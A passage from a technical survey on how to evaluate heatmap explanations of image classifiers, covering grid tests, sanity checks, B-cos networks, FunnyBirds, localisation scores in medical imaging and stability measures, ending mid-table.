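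The assumption that only the image of a class affects the score for that class can fail in a grid test. In one grid with dogs of two breeds, the features of the second dog affect the score for the first breed. A heatmap that marks both dogs is accurate but loses points.

Their stricter version, DiFull, rules this out. It runs each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and passes the resulting features to that photograph's own copy of the classifier. Pixels in the other photographs cannot affect that copy's score, so any heat there is an error. The top-left and bottom-right photographs also show the same class, which reveals explainers that mark everything resembling the class.

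Grad-CAM makes this mistake. Suppose each photograph has a single feature cell, and a channel for fur has the value 4 in the two dog photographs and 0 in the others. The top-left classifier gives its own cell a weight of 1, so the gradient is 1 in that cell and 0 in the other three, with an average of 0.25. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole channel by 0.25, which gives both dogs a value of 1 and a grid score of 0.5. Multiplying each feature by its own gradient instead gives the top-left dog a value of 4 and the other dog 0, for a score of 1.

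Grad-CAM and related methods scored worse on DiFull than on the ordinary grid, except for LayerCAM, which does not average the gradients. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients scored nearly perfectly. The gradient at a disconnected pixel is exactly zero, so any method that multiplies by it passes, even if its map is poor within the right photograph. Rao and colleagues therefore call a high score necessary but not sufficient. RISE did poorly on both versions because its random masks often leave pixels from several photographs visible together, and the method credits them equally.

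### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM normally starts from the last convolutional layer and explains only the short step from there to the class score. Integrated Gradients normally starts from the pixels and explains the whole network. Rao and colleagues argue that a fair comparison requires computing both at the same layer. To do this, they treat the earlier layers as fixed preprocessing and apply each explainer to the resulting features.

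Starting both methods from the same layer changed their ranking. At their usual layers, Grad-CAM did well on the ordinary grid test and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance. When both started from the last layer, the gap essentially disappeared. When both started from the pixels, Grad-CAM's median score on VGG19 was lower than that of a uniform map.

In a ResNet, average pooling and a linear classifier make the class score a linear function of the last layer's features. At that layer, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, gradient times feature, and Grad-CAM before its ReLU therefore produce the same map up to a constant factor, so their usual ranking reflects the layer at which each is normally applied.

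Fine-grained noise caused much of the poor result at the pixel level. On VGG19, blurring the Integrated Gradients map with a wide kernel raised its score above Grad-CAM's score at the last layer. LRP scored well at every layer, but only with settings that favour positive contributions. Rao and colleagues warn that two networks computing the same function can give different LRP maps, some of which mark pixels with no influence on the output.

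The same-layer rule applies to built-in maps too. Soft-CAM's evidence map comes from the last grid, so for a fair test it should be compared with a post-hoc map from the same grid. The Soft-CAM study also compared the map with explainers that start from the pixels.

The grid test is useless for attention maps such as CBAM's. These maps are not class-specific, so the same map is scored for all four classes. Its four shares add up to 100%, so its average score is always 25%, whether the map is faithful or random.

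### A network that cannot use the bottom of the picture

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, made the right answer known by building a network that cannot use the bottom of the image. They took a version of VGG16 whose last feature grid has 14 by 14 cells and permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the lowest nine rows to the first fully connected layer. Cells in the upper five rows still have receptive fields that reach well down the image, but the lowest 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the picture, cannot affect the output. The network remained realistic, as its first guess was right for 66.5% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 71.5% without this change.

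They tested it on two sets of 100 images, each image showing two animals of the same class, one above the other. Each image in the first set joins parts of two photographs, and an image generator produced the second set. The score is the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of the map's values in the blocked region, as a percentage of the norm for the whole map.

| Explainer | Joined photographs | Generated images |
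|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A uniform map would score about 49%, the square root of 24%, because these percentages are not shares of the heat. EigenCAM did slightly worse than a uniform map, while Grad-CAM did clearly better but was still far from zero.

The cause is again that these methods give each channel a single weight, so they mark the lower animal's fur along with the upper animal's. HiResCAM avoids this because the gradient in a blocked cell is zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that in a simple untrained network with more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM is positive on average wherever the image is not blank, even in the blocked part. This is little evidence about trained networks, because the result depends on random weights. They make the sum over channels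 as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU keeps only the positive values, so the average is positive.

HiResCAM's map can be wrong about individual pixels despite its perfect score. The map is zero over the lowest nine rows of the grid, which cover the bottom 144 pixel rows. But the network can use pixels in the upper 90 of those pixel rows, because they fall within the receptive fields of grid cells higher up.

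The study tested no built-in maps, and the failure mechanism it describes does not affect evidence maps. In Soft-CAM or BagNet, each cell's value is its own contribution to the class score, so a cell left out of the average contributes nothing. Attention maps fail for a different reason. CBAM computes its map before the features reach the blocked weights, and its sigmoid never returns exactly zero, so the map would give every blocked cell a positive value.

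Repeating the experiment with CBAM would take some care, because its channel weights are computed from the whole grid and would let the blocked region influence the output. Using only the spatial attention would still shrink that region from 54 pixel rows to about six, because its 7 by 7 kernel reaches three grid rows further down and each grid row corresponds to 16 pixels. Computing the attention from only the upper five grid rows would keep all 54 pixel rows blocked.

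### Scrambling the weights

A heatmap that reflects what a network has learned should change when someone replaces the learned weights with random ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomized the output layer, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input, comparing each new heatmap with the original. They also randomized one layer at a time, with similar results.

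The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation hardly did, even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The correlation between its signed maps fell to zero almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar, because the method multiplies the gradients by the image, which stays the same.

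How an explanation method is judged can depend on the similarity measure. When measured by structural similarity, Grad-CAM on Inception v3 was as insensitive as Guided Backpropagation. Reporting both signed and unsigned rank correlations is therefore safer than relying on one number or on how the maps look.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about the classes, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation changed too, but it still marked plausible parts of the objects.

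*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of weight scrambling depends on the task. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the object's outline. The paper used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. A faithful map of the trained network should mark only that object, and Guided Backpropagation passed this test. Its failure in the original scrambling test is therefore weaker evidence against it than it first appeared.

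Passing the test is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Grad-CAM passes the original test but highlights regions that a network cannot use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to the built-in map of its own network, HiT, and took the low similarity between the maps before and after scrambling as a sign of faithfulness. But, as with Ra-NEM's heatmaps, scrambling would change the map whether or not it was faithful.

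For an attention module, it matters which weights one scrambles. The table compares its map with Grad-CAM computed at the module's output.

| Weights scrambled | Attention map | Grad-CAM | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers after the module | Stays exactly the same | Should change | Whether the predictions have become random |
| The module only | Should change | May change | Whether the predictions change |
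| Layers before the module | Should change | Should change | Whether the attention map still follows edges |

The first row shows that no attention map contains information about how later layers use the features. Scrambling layers from the output downwards would leave a CBAM map unchanged until it reached the module, even though the predictions would have become useless long before. In the second row, the map is almost certain to change, so the useful test is whether the predictions change too. If they stay the same, the network did not depend on the pattern the module had learned.

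The third row tests whether the map depends on learned features. CBAM's spatial part receives only the average and maximum across channels, and random convolutions still respond to edges, so its map could change little after scrambling. A useful baseline is the similarity between the trained network's maps for two different photographs. A module that always favours the centre would produce similar maps for both photographs, as well as before and after scrambling.

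### B-cos networks

An evidence map divides the class score among grid cells, which leaves open which pixels fed each cell. B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, introduced, divide the score among the pixels. They replace the usual weighted sum $w^{T}x$ with

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w) = \hat w^{T}x\;|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1},$$

where $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1 and $\cos(x,\hat w)$ measures how closely the input points in the same direction. With $B=1$ this is an ordinary weighted sum. A larger $B$ shrinks the output when weights and input are poorly aligned. For an input of length 10 and $B=2$, a cosine of 0.9 gives 8.1, while a cosine of 0.5 gives only 2.5. Training therefore pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that they detect.

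For a given image, the cosine factor is just a number that rescales each row of a layer's weights. Each layer is then a matrix $\tilde W_l$, and multiplying the matrices reduces the whole network to one linear map that depends on the image:

$$f(x) = \tilde W_L\cdots\tilde W_2\,\tilde W_1\,x = W(x)\,x.$$

Each pixel's value in the heatmap for class $c$ is the sum, over the colour channels, of each input value times the matching entry in row $c$ of $W(x)$. In the convolutional versions, these pixel values add up exactly to the class score because the models have no bias terms. The transformer versions add a learned position code to the image patches, so their maps leave out part of the score.

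Exactness alone does not explain the quality of the maps. A network built from weighted sums and ReLUs also reduces to a linear map for each image, apart from its biases. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the method to graph neural networks, notes that the weights of such a map don't generally align with the input. In tests on small photographs, *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) found that grid scores rose significantly with $B$, while accuracy fell from 93.8% at $B=1.25$ to 92.4% at $B=2.5$.

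An exact division of the output among the inputs also does not show how the output would change if the image changed. Take a single unit with $B=2$, $\hat w = (1, 0)$ and input $(3, 4)$. The cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The map assigns all of this to the first input and zero to the second. Setting the second input to 0 raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. The second input was therefore lowering the output by 1.2, but the map misses this effect because it is computed with the cosine held fixed.

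Three measurements in the 2023 study separate the network's effect from the explainer's. The study used grids of nine ImageNet photographs, so chance is 11%. The last column gives the B-cos network's accuracy, with the change from the ordinary network in brackets.

| Network | Integrated Gradients, ordinary network | Integrated Gradients, B-cos network | Built-in map, B-cos network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
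| VGG-11 | 21.1% | 59.2% | 85.6% | 69.0% (−1.4) |
| ResNet-50 | 26.9% | 57.5% | 90.2% | 75.9% (−0.2) |
| DenseNet-121 | 23.0% | 50.9% | 92.1% | 73.6% (−0.8) |
| ResNet-50, longer training | 27.6% | 45.2% | 86.2% | 79.5% (−1.4) |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, longer training | 23.1% | 31.9% | 69.6% | 77.5% (−5.0) |

For the first ResNet-50, replacing the ordinary network with a B-cos network raised Integrated Gradients' score by about 31 points, and switching from Integrated Gradients to the built-in map added another 33. Part of the first gain may come from the training loss. The B-cos networks were trained with binary cross-entropy and the ordinary ones with cross-entropy, and Gairola and colleagues found that this difference alone can change grid scores by tens of points.

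The second gain is the strongest result so far favoring a built-in map over a post-hoc one on the same network, though Integrated Gradients is a weak baseline when computed at the pixels. Grad-CAM also did well, but Böhle and colleagues discount it because it explains only the last part of the network and gives a much coarser map. Under the same-layer rule, it should be compared with the B-cos contributions computed at the last layer.

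The larger B-cos transformers were about as accurate as ordinary transformers, but the smallest was 10.3 points less accurate. On grids of four photographs, the B-cos models' built-in maps scored between 70% and 87%. Attention rollout scored 25%, as any method that produces the same map for every class must.

Some B-cos networks also learned to draw positive evidence for every class from the edges of the picture and then use the object to subtract evidence from the wrong classes. The heatmaps showed this correctly but were hard to interpret because they marked the picture's border. Subtracting the average map over all classes made the object visible. For the final networks, Böhle and colleagues changed the training targets so that the networks would rely on positive evidence instead.

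The first version of B-cos networks made training and prediction up to 60% slower. *B-cosification* (2024) avoids training from scratch by converting existing networks. The original networks had grid scores between 20% and 25%, and the converted ones scored about 90%, close to B-cos networks trained from the start.

### Birds with removable parts

Grid tests show whether the heat falls on the right photograph, but not whether it is correct within that photograph. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tests correctness within an image, using 50 species of computer-drawn birds, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Many of the 50,000 training images lack some parts, and these are labelled with every species that has all the remaining parts. Because the networks were trained on incomplete birds, the change in the class score when the experimenter removes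 a beak shows how much the beak mattered.

The measure closest to faithfulness compares two rankings of the five parts, by the heat on each part and by the drop in score when it disappears. The study rescales the rank correlation $\rho$ to $(1+\rho)/2$, so 0.5 means no relation. Class separation asks for heatmaps of two other species, each of which shares two different parts with the bird, and checks whether each map favours the right parts. Completeness combines checks on whether the marked parts are sufficient and necessary, and whether the map leaves out irrelevant ones. These are nine of the 24 model-explainer pairs:

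| Network and explainer | Part ranking | Class separation | Completeness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, built-in map | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| B-cos ResNet-50, built-in map | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| ProtoPNet, built-in prototypes | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| VGG16, Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
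| Vision transformer, RISE | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Vision transformer, LRP | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Vision transformer, attention rollout | 0.76 | – | 0.81 | 0.52 |

BagNet has the best mean, but two post-hoc pairs come close. RISE on the transformer has the best part ranking score of all 24 pairs, but its lead over BagNet and rollout is too small to matter, since this score differed by up to 0.03 between two training runs. Rollout's mean is low because it has no class index and the study counted its missing class separation score as zero. Its other two scores average 0.79.

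ProtoPNet shows that a built-in explanation can be much worse than a post-hoc one. It classifies an image by comparing the image's patches with typical patches from the training images, called prototypes, and shows the matches as its explanation. Its part-ranking score of 0.24 corresponds to a correlation of −0.52, so the parts it marked more strongly tended to matter less. More than a quarter of the patches it highlighted touched no part of the bird. Some of this poor performance may come from converting boxes around patches into a score for each part.

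The choice of network mattered as much as the choice of explainer. Grad-CAM's part-ranking score was 0.75 on VGG16 and 0.55 on ResNet-50, although both networks classified at least 99% of the birds correctly. The score was lower on ResNet-50 even though, of the two networks, it is the one where Grad-CAM's division among the cells is exact, apart from negative values. A likely reason is that ResNet-50's last grid is coarser than VGG16's, while eyes and beaks are small. Hesse and colleagues ran no post-hoc explainers on BagNet or the B-cos network, so their comparison of those networks' built-in maps with post-hoc maps is also a comparison between different networks.

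The right answer is also less certain than in a network with blocked weights. Removing one part at a time reliably shows which parts matter only if the parts act independently. If the beak and the wings each identify a species on their own, removing either may barely change the score, even though the network uses both. A heatmap that marks both would then get no credit for doing so.

None of the 24 pairs includes a convolutional attention module such as CBAM. The part-ranking score would suit such a module well because the score needs a single heatmap per image and no class index. The method also extends to real photographs, as in the patch-removal benchmark the same three researchers published in 2024.

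## Measuring whether the highlighted place is the right one

Photographs and medical scans, unlike computer-drawn birds, do not come with a record of which parts matter. People can outline the object or lesion instead, and a localisation score measures how closely a heatmap matches that outline.

### Three scores for one small map

The pointing game counts a hit if the brightest place on the heatmap lies inside the outline, and its score is the share of images with a hit. Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap score from the wafer-map study. It compares the outlined region $M$ with the region $B$ where the heatmap reaches some threshold. Relevance mass is the share of the heatmap's total that falls inside the outline. With $H_i$ for the value at place $i$,

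$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|B\cap M|}{|B\cup M|}, \qquad \text{relevance mass} = \frac{\sum_{i\in M}H_i}{\sum_i H_i}.$$

In this invented map, the lesion covers the four cells in bold:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 6 | **5** | **0** |
| Row 3 | 0 | 2 | **4** | **1** |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The brightest cell, with the value 6, is just outside the lesion, so this counts as a miss in the pointing game. The relevance mass is 10/20 = 0.5. If $B$ contains the cells with at least half the maximum value, it consists of the 6, the 5 and the 4. Two of these are in the lesion, and $B$ and the lesion together cover five cells, so the IoU is 2/5 = 0.4. Raising the threshold to 5 would halve the IoU to 0.2.

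Chance scores depend on the size of the lesion. Here the lesion covers a quarter of the grid, so a uniform map has a relevance mass of 0.25, a randomly picked cell is a hit a quarter of the time, and marking the whole grid gives an IoU of 0.25.

IoU is lower when a map leaves part of the object dark, even if the network does not use that part. If a classifier recognises cats by the face, and the face fills a tenth of the cat, a map that correctly highlights only the face has an IoU of just 0.1.

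Relevance mass depends on the map's lowest values. Adding 1 to every cell of the small map lowers its relevance mass from 0.5 to 14/36, or 0.39, but does not change its pointing game result or its IoU at half the maximum. This puts attention maps at a disadvantage against Grad-CAM, because a sigmoid never returns zero, while Grad-CAM's ReLU often does. Subtracting each map's minimum before scoring removes the offset. The "precision" that Berens used to test Soft-CAM on chest X-rays counts only positive evidence, which avoids part of the problem.

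### What "consistent" localisation can mean

Consistent localisation may mean that, across many images, an explainer's heatmaps match outlines drawn by people, that its heatmaps for different images of one class agree with each other, or that a heatmap flips or rotates along with its image. Only the first meaning requires outlines. Seed stability is a different property, measured by comparing networks trained from different random seeds.

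*Quantifying Explanation Consistency* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) proposes the C-Score, which measures how well a network's heatmaps agree across the images of a class that it classified correctly. The heatmaps are compared in pairs using soft IoU, which needs no threshold, and the results are combined with extra weight for bright areas and confident predictions. In its usual form, soft IoU adds up the smaller of the two values at each place and divides by the sum of the larger ones. For two-cell maps with values (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), this gives (0.6 + 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67.

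Elangovan and Ting computed the consistency score for six explainers related to CAM while training three convolutional networks on chest X-rays for 30 epochs (passes through the training data). Consistency and classification performance did not always rise and fall together. One explainer's maps could collapse while the classifier was at its best, and an average over classes could hide a class with inconsistent maps. On one network, ScoreCAM's maps deteriorated one checkpoint before the classifier failed, so they suggest using the score as an early warning during training. *ConsensusXAI* introduces a similar measure, the Consensus Alignment Score, and a combined heatmap for each class.

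High agreement between heatmaps within a class is not always desirable. Suppose half the patients have pneumonia at the same spot in the left lung and half at the same spot in the right. Perfect heatmaps would agree fully within each half and not at all between the halves, so the average soft IoU over all pairs would be about 0.5. An explainer that drew the same disc on every image would score 1. The C-Score is therefore more useful for following one network during training than for deciding which of two explainers is right.

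For flips and rotations, the test compares the heatmap of the altered image, $g(T(x))$, with the altered heatmap of the original image, $T(g(x))$. A heatmap that is always a disc at the centre also passes, at least for flips. The alteration must also leave the label unchanged. A tight crop of a brain scan, for example, may cut out the tumour.

### Tighter heatmaps of brain tumours

None of the localisation formulas uses the network's output, so a good score alone cannot show that the network depends on the highlighted place. On the product photographs in the wafer-map study, attention rollout had the best overlap with the defects but the worst deletion score of the networks' own explainers.

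Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, examined the difference on brain scans. They trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of tumour, once with the ordinary classification loss and once with an added term called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC). For each scan $x_i$ in a batch, training draws a random crop and flip $T_i$. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between $T_i(g(x_i))$, the altered heatmap of scan $i$, and $g(T_j(x_j))$, the heatmap of the altered scan $j$. The added loss for scan $i$ is

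$$L_i = -\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}},$$

with $\tau = 0.5$. It is low when the two heatmaps of one scan match and the heatmaps of other scans look different. In a batch of two, a similarity of 0.9 for the same scan and 0.5 for the other gives a loss of 0.37. A heatmap that was the same for every scan would have two equal similarities and a loss of 0.69, so a fixed disc earns no credit. The loss also works against a high C-Score, because it pushes apart the heatmaps of different patients with the same type of tumour.

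The data were 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. Radiologists had outlined the tumours, and neither network was trained on the outlines. Akter and colleagues split the patients into five groups, keeping each patient's slices together, and tested on each group in turn. They used the same splits and a single random seed for both networks, and applied Grad-CAM at the last convolutional stage of each. Region removal in the table below is a deletion test that removes whole segments of the scan, about 70 in all, and higher scores are better. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the five groups.

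| Measure | Ordinary training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% ± 1.91 | 94.87% ± 1.56 |
| Pointing game | 27.24% ± 3.76 | 36.02% ± 4.00 |
| Relevance mass | 11.17% ± 1.60 | 18.01% ± 2.70 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

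Localisation improved for all three types of tumour, but the faithfulness results were mixed. CGC scored better on insertion, ordinary training scored better on deletion, and neither scored better on region removal. Akter and colleagues conclude that a gain in localisation should not count as a gain in faithfulness. They draw no conclusions from the small differences, and they used only one seed, so their results can't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

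The insertion and deletion scores both rose by 0.05, so their difference, which Møller and colleagues used to measure faithfulness, is 0.37 for both networks. We would expect this if the CGC network stayed more confident when part of the scan was missing, whatever the order of removal. Scoring a random pixel order on both networks would have tested this explanation, but Møller and colleagues report no such control.

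The results by tumour type also suggest that the networks' response to damaged scans affects these scores. With ordinary training, meningiomas had an insertion score of 0.96 and a deletion score of 0.69, while pituitary tumours had 0.43 and 0.07. A network that predicts "meningioma" whenever most of the scan is hidden would produce this pattern with almost any heatmap. The excellent deletion score for pituitary tumours is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness, and their heatmaps hit the tumour in only 7% of scans.

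It is unclear whether those heatmaps were wrong. The networks classified more than 94% of the pituitary tumours correctly, and Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that information outside the tumour, such as the choice of slice and the surrounding anatomy, can reveal its type in this dataset. A faithful heatmap of a network that uses such clues would miss the tumour. The coarse grid may also explain some of the misses. A standard ResNet-50 reduces these 384 by 384 pixel scans to a grid of 12 by 12 cells, so the brightest pixel of the stretched map can easily fall beside a small tumour.

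The study did not measure how well the heatmaps followed flips and crops, although CGC trains for this. In the published examples, the heatmaps look more consistent when CGC is used, but Akter and colleagues treat these examples only as illustrations.

### Training heatmaps to match outlines

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, report gains in both localisation and faithfulness. They call a model's Grad-CAM map its "attention", so their method, Class Activation Map Attention Learning, has nothing to do with attention modules. It uses people's outlines during training. For a heatmap with values between 0 and 1, let $\alpha$ be its average inside the outline and $\beta$ its average outside. Training minimises

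$$\text{classification loss} + \lambda(\beta - \alpha).$$

For the small map above, scaled so that its brightest cell is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.42 and $\beta$ is 0.14. The loss rewards a map for filling the whole outline as well as for staying inside it. Hundal and colleagues think a model's decisions are less reliable when it relies on a small part of an object, though they acknowledge that some researchers think a model needs only part of an object to recognise it.

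The experiments used six types of network and three datasets: breast ultrasound scans, photographs of pets, and photographs of flowers. Each combination went through ten-fold cross-validation. The comparison networks had either ordinary training or guidance from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text. The CLIP-guided networks learned to match CLIP's heatmaps, which were often patchy or in the wrong place. The table gives the average IoU in percent for three of the six networks.

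| Network | Ultrasound: ordinary | Ultrasound: CLIP-guided | Ultrasound: CAMAL | Pets: ordinary | Pets: CLIP-guided | Pets: CAMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 14.4 | 2.2 | 33.9 | 10.8 | 2.5 | 67.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 2.0 | 2.7 | 36.1 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 71.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 44.0 | 7.9 | 3.2 | 79.9 |

The gains are very large, but the training loss and the test score both compare Grad-CAM maps with outlines. As with Draelos and Carin's organ penalty, the gains mainly show that the network learned what it was trained to do.

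The faithfulness results are more informative. Hundal and colleagues computed deletion and insertion scores with a black fill. Their headline gain of over 35% is relative to CLIP guidance: the deletion score was 39% lower and the insertion score 35.3% higher. But CLIP guidance is a weak baseline, because it often gave worse overlap than ordinary training. Compared with ordinary training, the deletion score was 13.6% lower and the insertion score 6.4% higher.

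Unlike in the brain-tumour study, both scores improved. A general rise in confidence would have made the deletion score worse, so it can't explain the whole result. But CAMAL also changed the networks' accuracy, for example from 71.9% to 83.8% for ConvNeXt-T on ultrasound, and this could have affected the scores because they are raw probabilities. Hundal and colleagues pooled the faithfulness curves over all 18 combinations of network and dataset, so a few combinations may account for much of the gain.

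A control that used the human outline as a heatmap on the ordinary network would help to separate a change in the network from a change in the map. If removing the outlined object lowered that network's confidence as quickly as removing the pixels highlighted by CAMAL's heatmap lowers the confidence of CAMAL's network, the ordinary network probably already relied on the object, and its Grad-CAM maps failed to show it.

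The penalty also can't guarantee that the network uses the object. Each cell of the last grid can depend on distant pixels, so a network could satisfy the loss by carrying background evidence into the cells over the object. Removing background pixels would partly expose this, because they would still affect the prediction.

The two studies differ in ways that could account for their results:

| | Brain-tumour study | CAMAL |
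|---|---|---|
| What the added loss rewards | A heatmap that moves with the scan | A heatmap that fills the outline |
| Outlines in training | No | Yes |
| Networks | One | Six |
| Images | MRI with known clues outside the tumour | Ultrasound, pets and flowers |
| Change in localisation | 7 to 9 points | About 20 to 75 points of IoU |
| Faithfulness against ordinary training | Mixed | Better on both scores |

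CAMAL shows that localisation and faithfulness scores can improve together, but the brain-tumour study shows that they don't always. Both studies compare Grad-CAM maps from differently trained networks, so neither shows whether a built-in map localises better than a post-hoc one.

### Heatmaps against a template

A map that highlights only the centre is a useful baseline for photographs, but medical findings have their own typical locations. An enlarged heart, for example, always appears in roughly the same place, so an explanation method can score well by highlighting that place without locating anything in the particular image.

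One can build a baseline for an explainer by averaging the outlines of each finding in the training images and using this template as the heatmap for every test image with that finding. Suppose that 80 of 100 lesions are in typical positions and 20 are not. The template hits 70% of the typical lesions and 5% of the others, while the explainer hits 70% and 40%. Overall, the explainer scores 64% and the template 57%, which makes the explainer look barely useful, even though it does much better than the template on unusual lesions and only matches it on typical ones.

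Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad found a similar pattern when they audited chest X-ray models for a paper accepted at the MICCAI 2026 conference. They compared heatmaps from MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5 with radiologists' markings on three public datasets and an additional group of patients with a collapsed lung. According to the Russian-language news report *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), the heatmaps were no more accurate than simple anatomical templates on typical cases. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma located the finding from the image itself only on unusual cases.

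The audited models are vision-language models, which take an image and text and produce text. The audit also found that they localised less well without information about the diagnosis. Its principal investigator, Syed Faizan, told The New Indian Express that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. A convolutional classifier receives no text about the diagnosis, so the audit's scores do not apply to it, but the template test does.

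In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) applied the same protocol to vision-language models and image classifiers. In most of the vision-language models, attention to a patch correlated weakly and negatively (−0.05 to −0.17) with how much covering that patch changed the answer. Heatmaps from two classifiers trained on chest X-rays did significantly better than shuffled heatmaps on every measure. This suggests that the poor results come from the vision-language heatmaps and not from the test.

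Another option is to adjust the scores statistically. In *endoExplain*, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026) did this for colonoscopy images, accounting for each lesion's size and how central it was. They trained three convolutional networks with three seeds each and tested several methods related to CAM. Among 172 images that the classifier scored at 0.90 or higher, the share of heatmaps whose brightest point missed the lesion ranged from 4.1% to 62.2%, depending on the explainer. The ranking of the explainers also varied between networks. A built-in map could therefore look much better or much worse than post-hoc explanation, depending on which post-hoc method it is compared with.

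### Heatmaps against radiologists

A template gives a lower limit for a useful score, and a second group of experts gives a realistic upper limit, since people do not outline a lesion identically. Adriel Saporta and colleagues used this design in a chest X-ray benchmark first released in 2021 and later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They tested seven post-hoc methods, including Grad-CAM, on ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. They used ensembles of 30 convolutional networks for each combination of method and architecture, according to AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others outlined the same images for comparison.

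The heatmaps consistently located the findings less well than the radiologists did. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the study's leaders, said in Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time* that heatmaps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. The benchmark included no built-in attention maps. When a heatmap highlighted the wrong place, the comparison also couldn't determine whether the network had relied on that place or the heatmap was inaccurate.

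The gap also appears in later work. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same benchmark's data and reported a localisation accuracy of 59.9% for a convolutional network and 80.1% for radiologists. Larger networks may not close the gap, judging by the title of *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026).

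A heatmap that matches an outline more closely is also not always more useful to a doctor. In the Hyderabad audit, two radiologists rated heatmaps for 124 cases. They preferred MedGemma's, although MAIRA-2's overlapped more with the marked regions. The researchers suggest that a broader heatmap can be more helpful because radiologists also examine the tissue around an abnormality to see how far the disease extends. Including that tissue lowers a heatmap's scores on both IoU and relevance mass.

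## Measuring stability across training runs and small image changes

Researchers measure input stability by altering an image slightly and comparing the same trained network's heatmaps for the original and altered versions. They measure seed stability by comparing heatmaps of the same image from several networks that differ only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training images.

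Low seed stability may come from changes in the network after retraining rather than a flaw in the explanation method. Two networks can assign an image the same class based on different parts of it, and faithful heatmaps must then differ. Researchers can check for this by covering the same patches for both networks and correlating the drops in class score. If the drops correlate at only 0.6, heatmaps that correlate at 0.95 fail to show a real difference between the networks.

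### Three ways to compare two heatmaps

Spearman's rank correlation ranks all the pixels of each heatmap by brightness and correlates the two sets of ranks. It is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated orders. The overlap of top pixels, $J_k$, considers only the $k$ brightest pixels of each heatmap, $T_k(A)$ and $T_k(B)$, and divides the number in both sets by the number in either. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the two maps within a small sliding window and averages the results:

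$$J_k=\frac{|T_k(A)\cap T_k(B)|}{|T_k(A)\cup T_k(B)|},\qquad \mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_A\mu_B+c_1)(2\sigma_{AB}+c_2)}{(\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+c_1)(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+c_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of each map within the window, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero.

The measures can disagree even on a strip of six cells with the values 10, 6, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table compares this strip with two altered versions. For SSIM, the whole strip is treated as one window and its values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

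| Altered strip | Rank correlation | Overlap of the brightest cell | SSIM |
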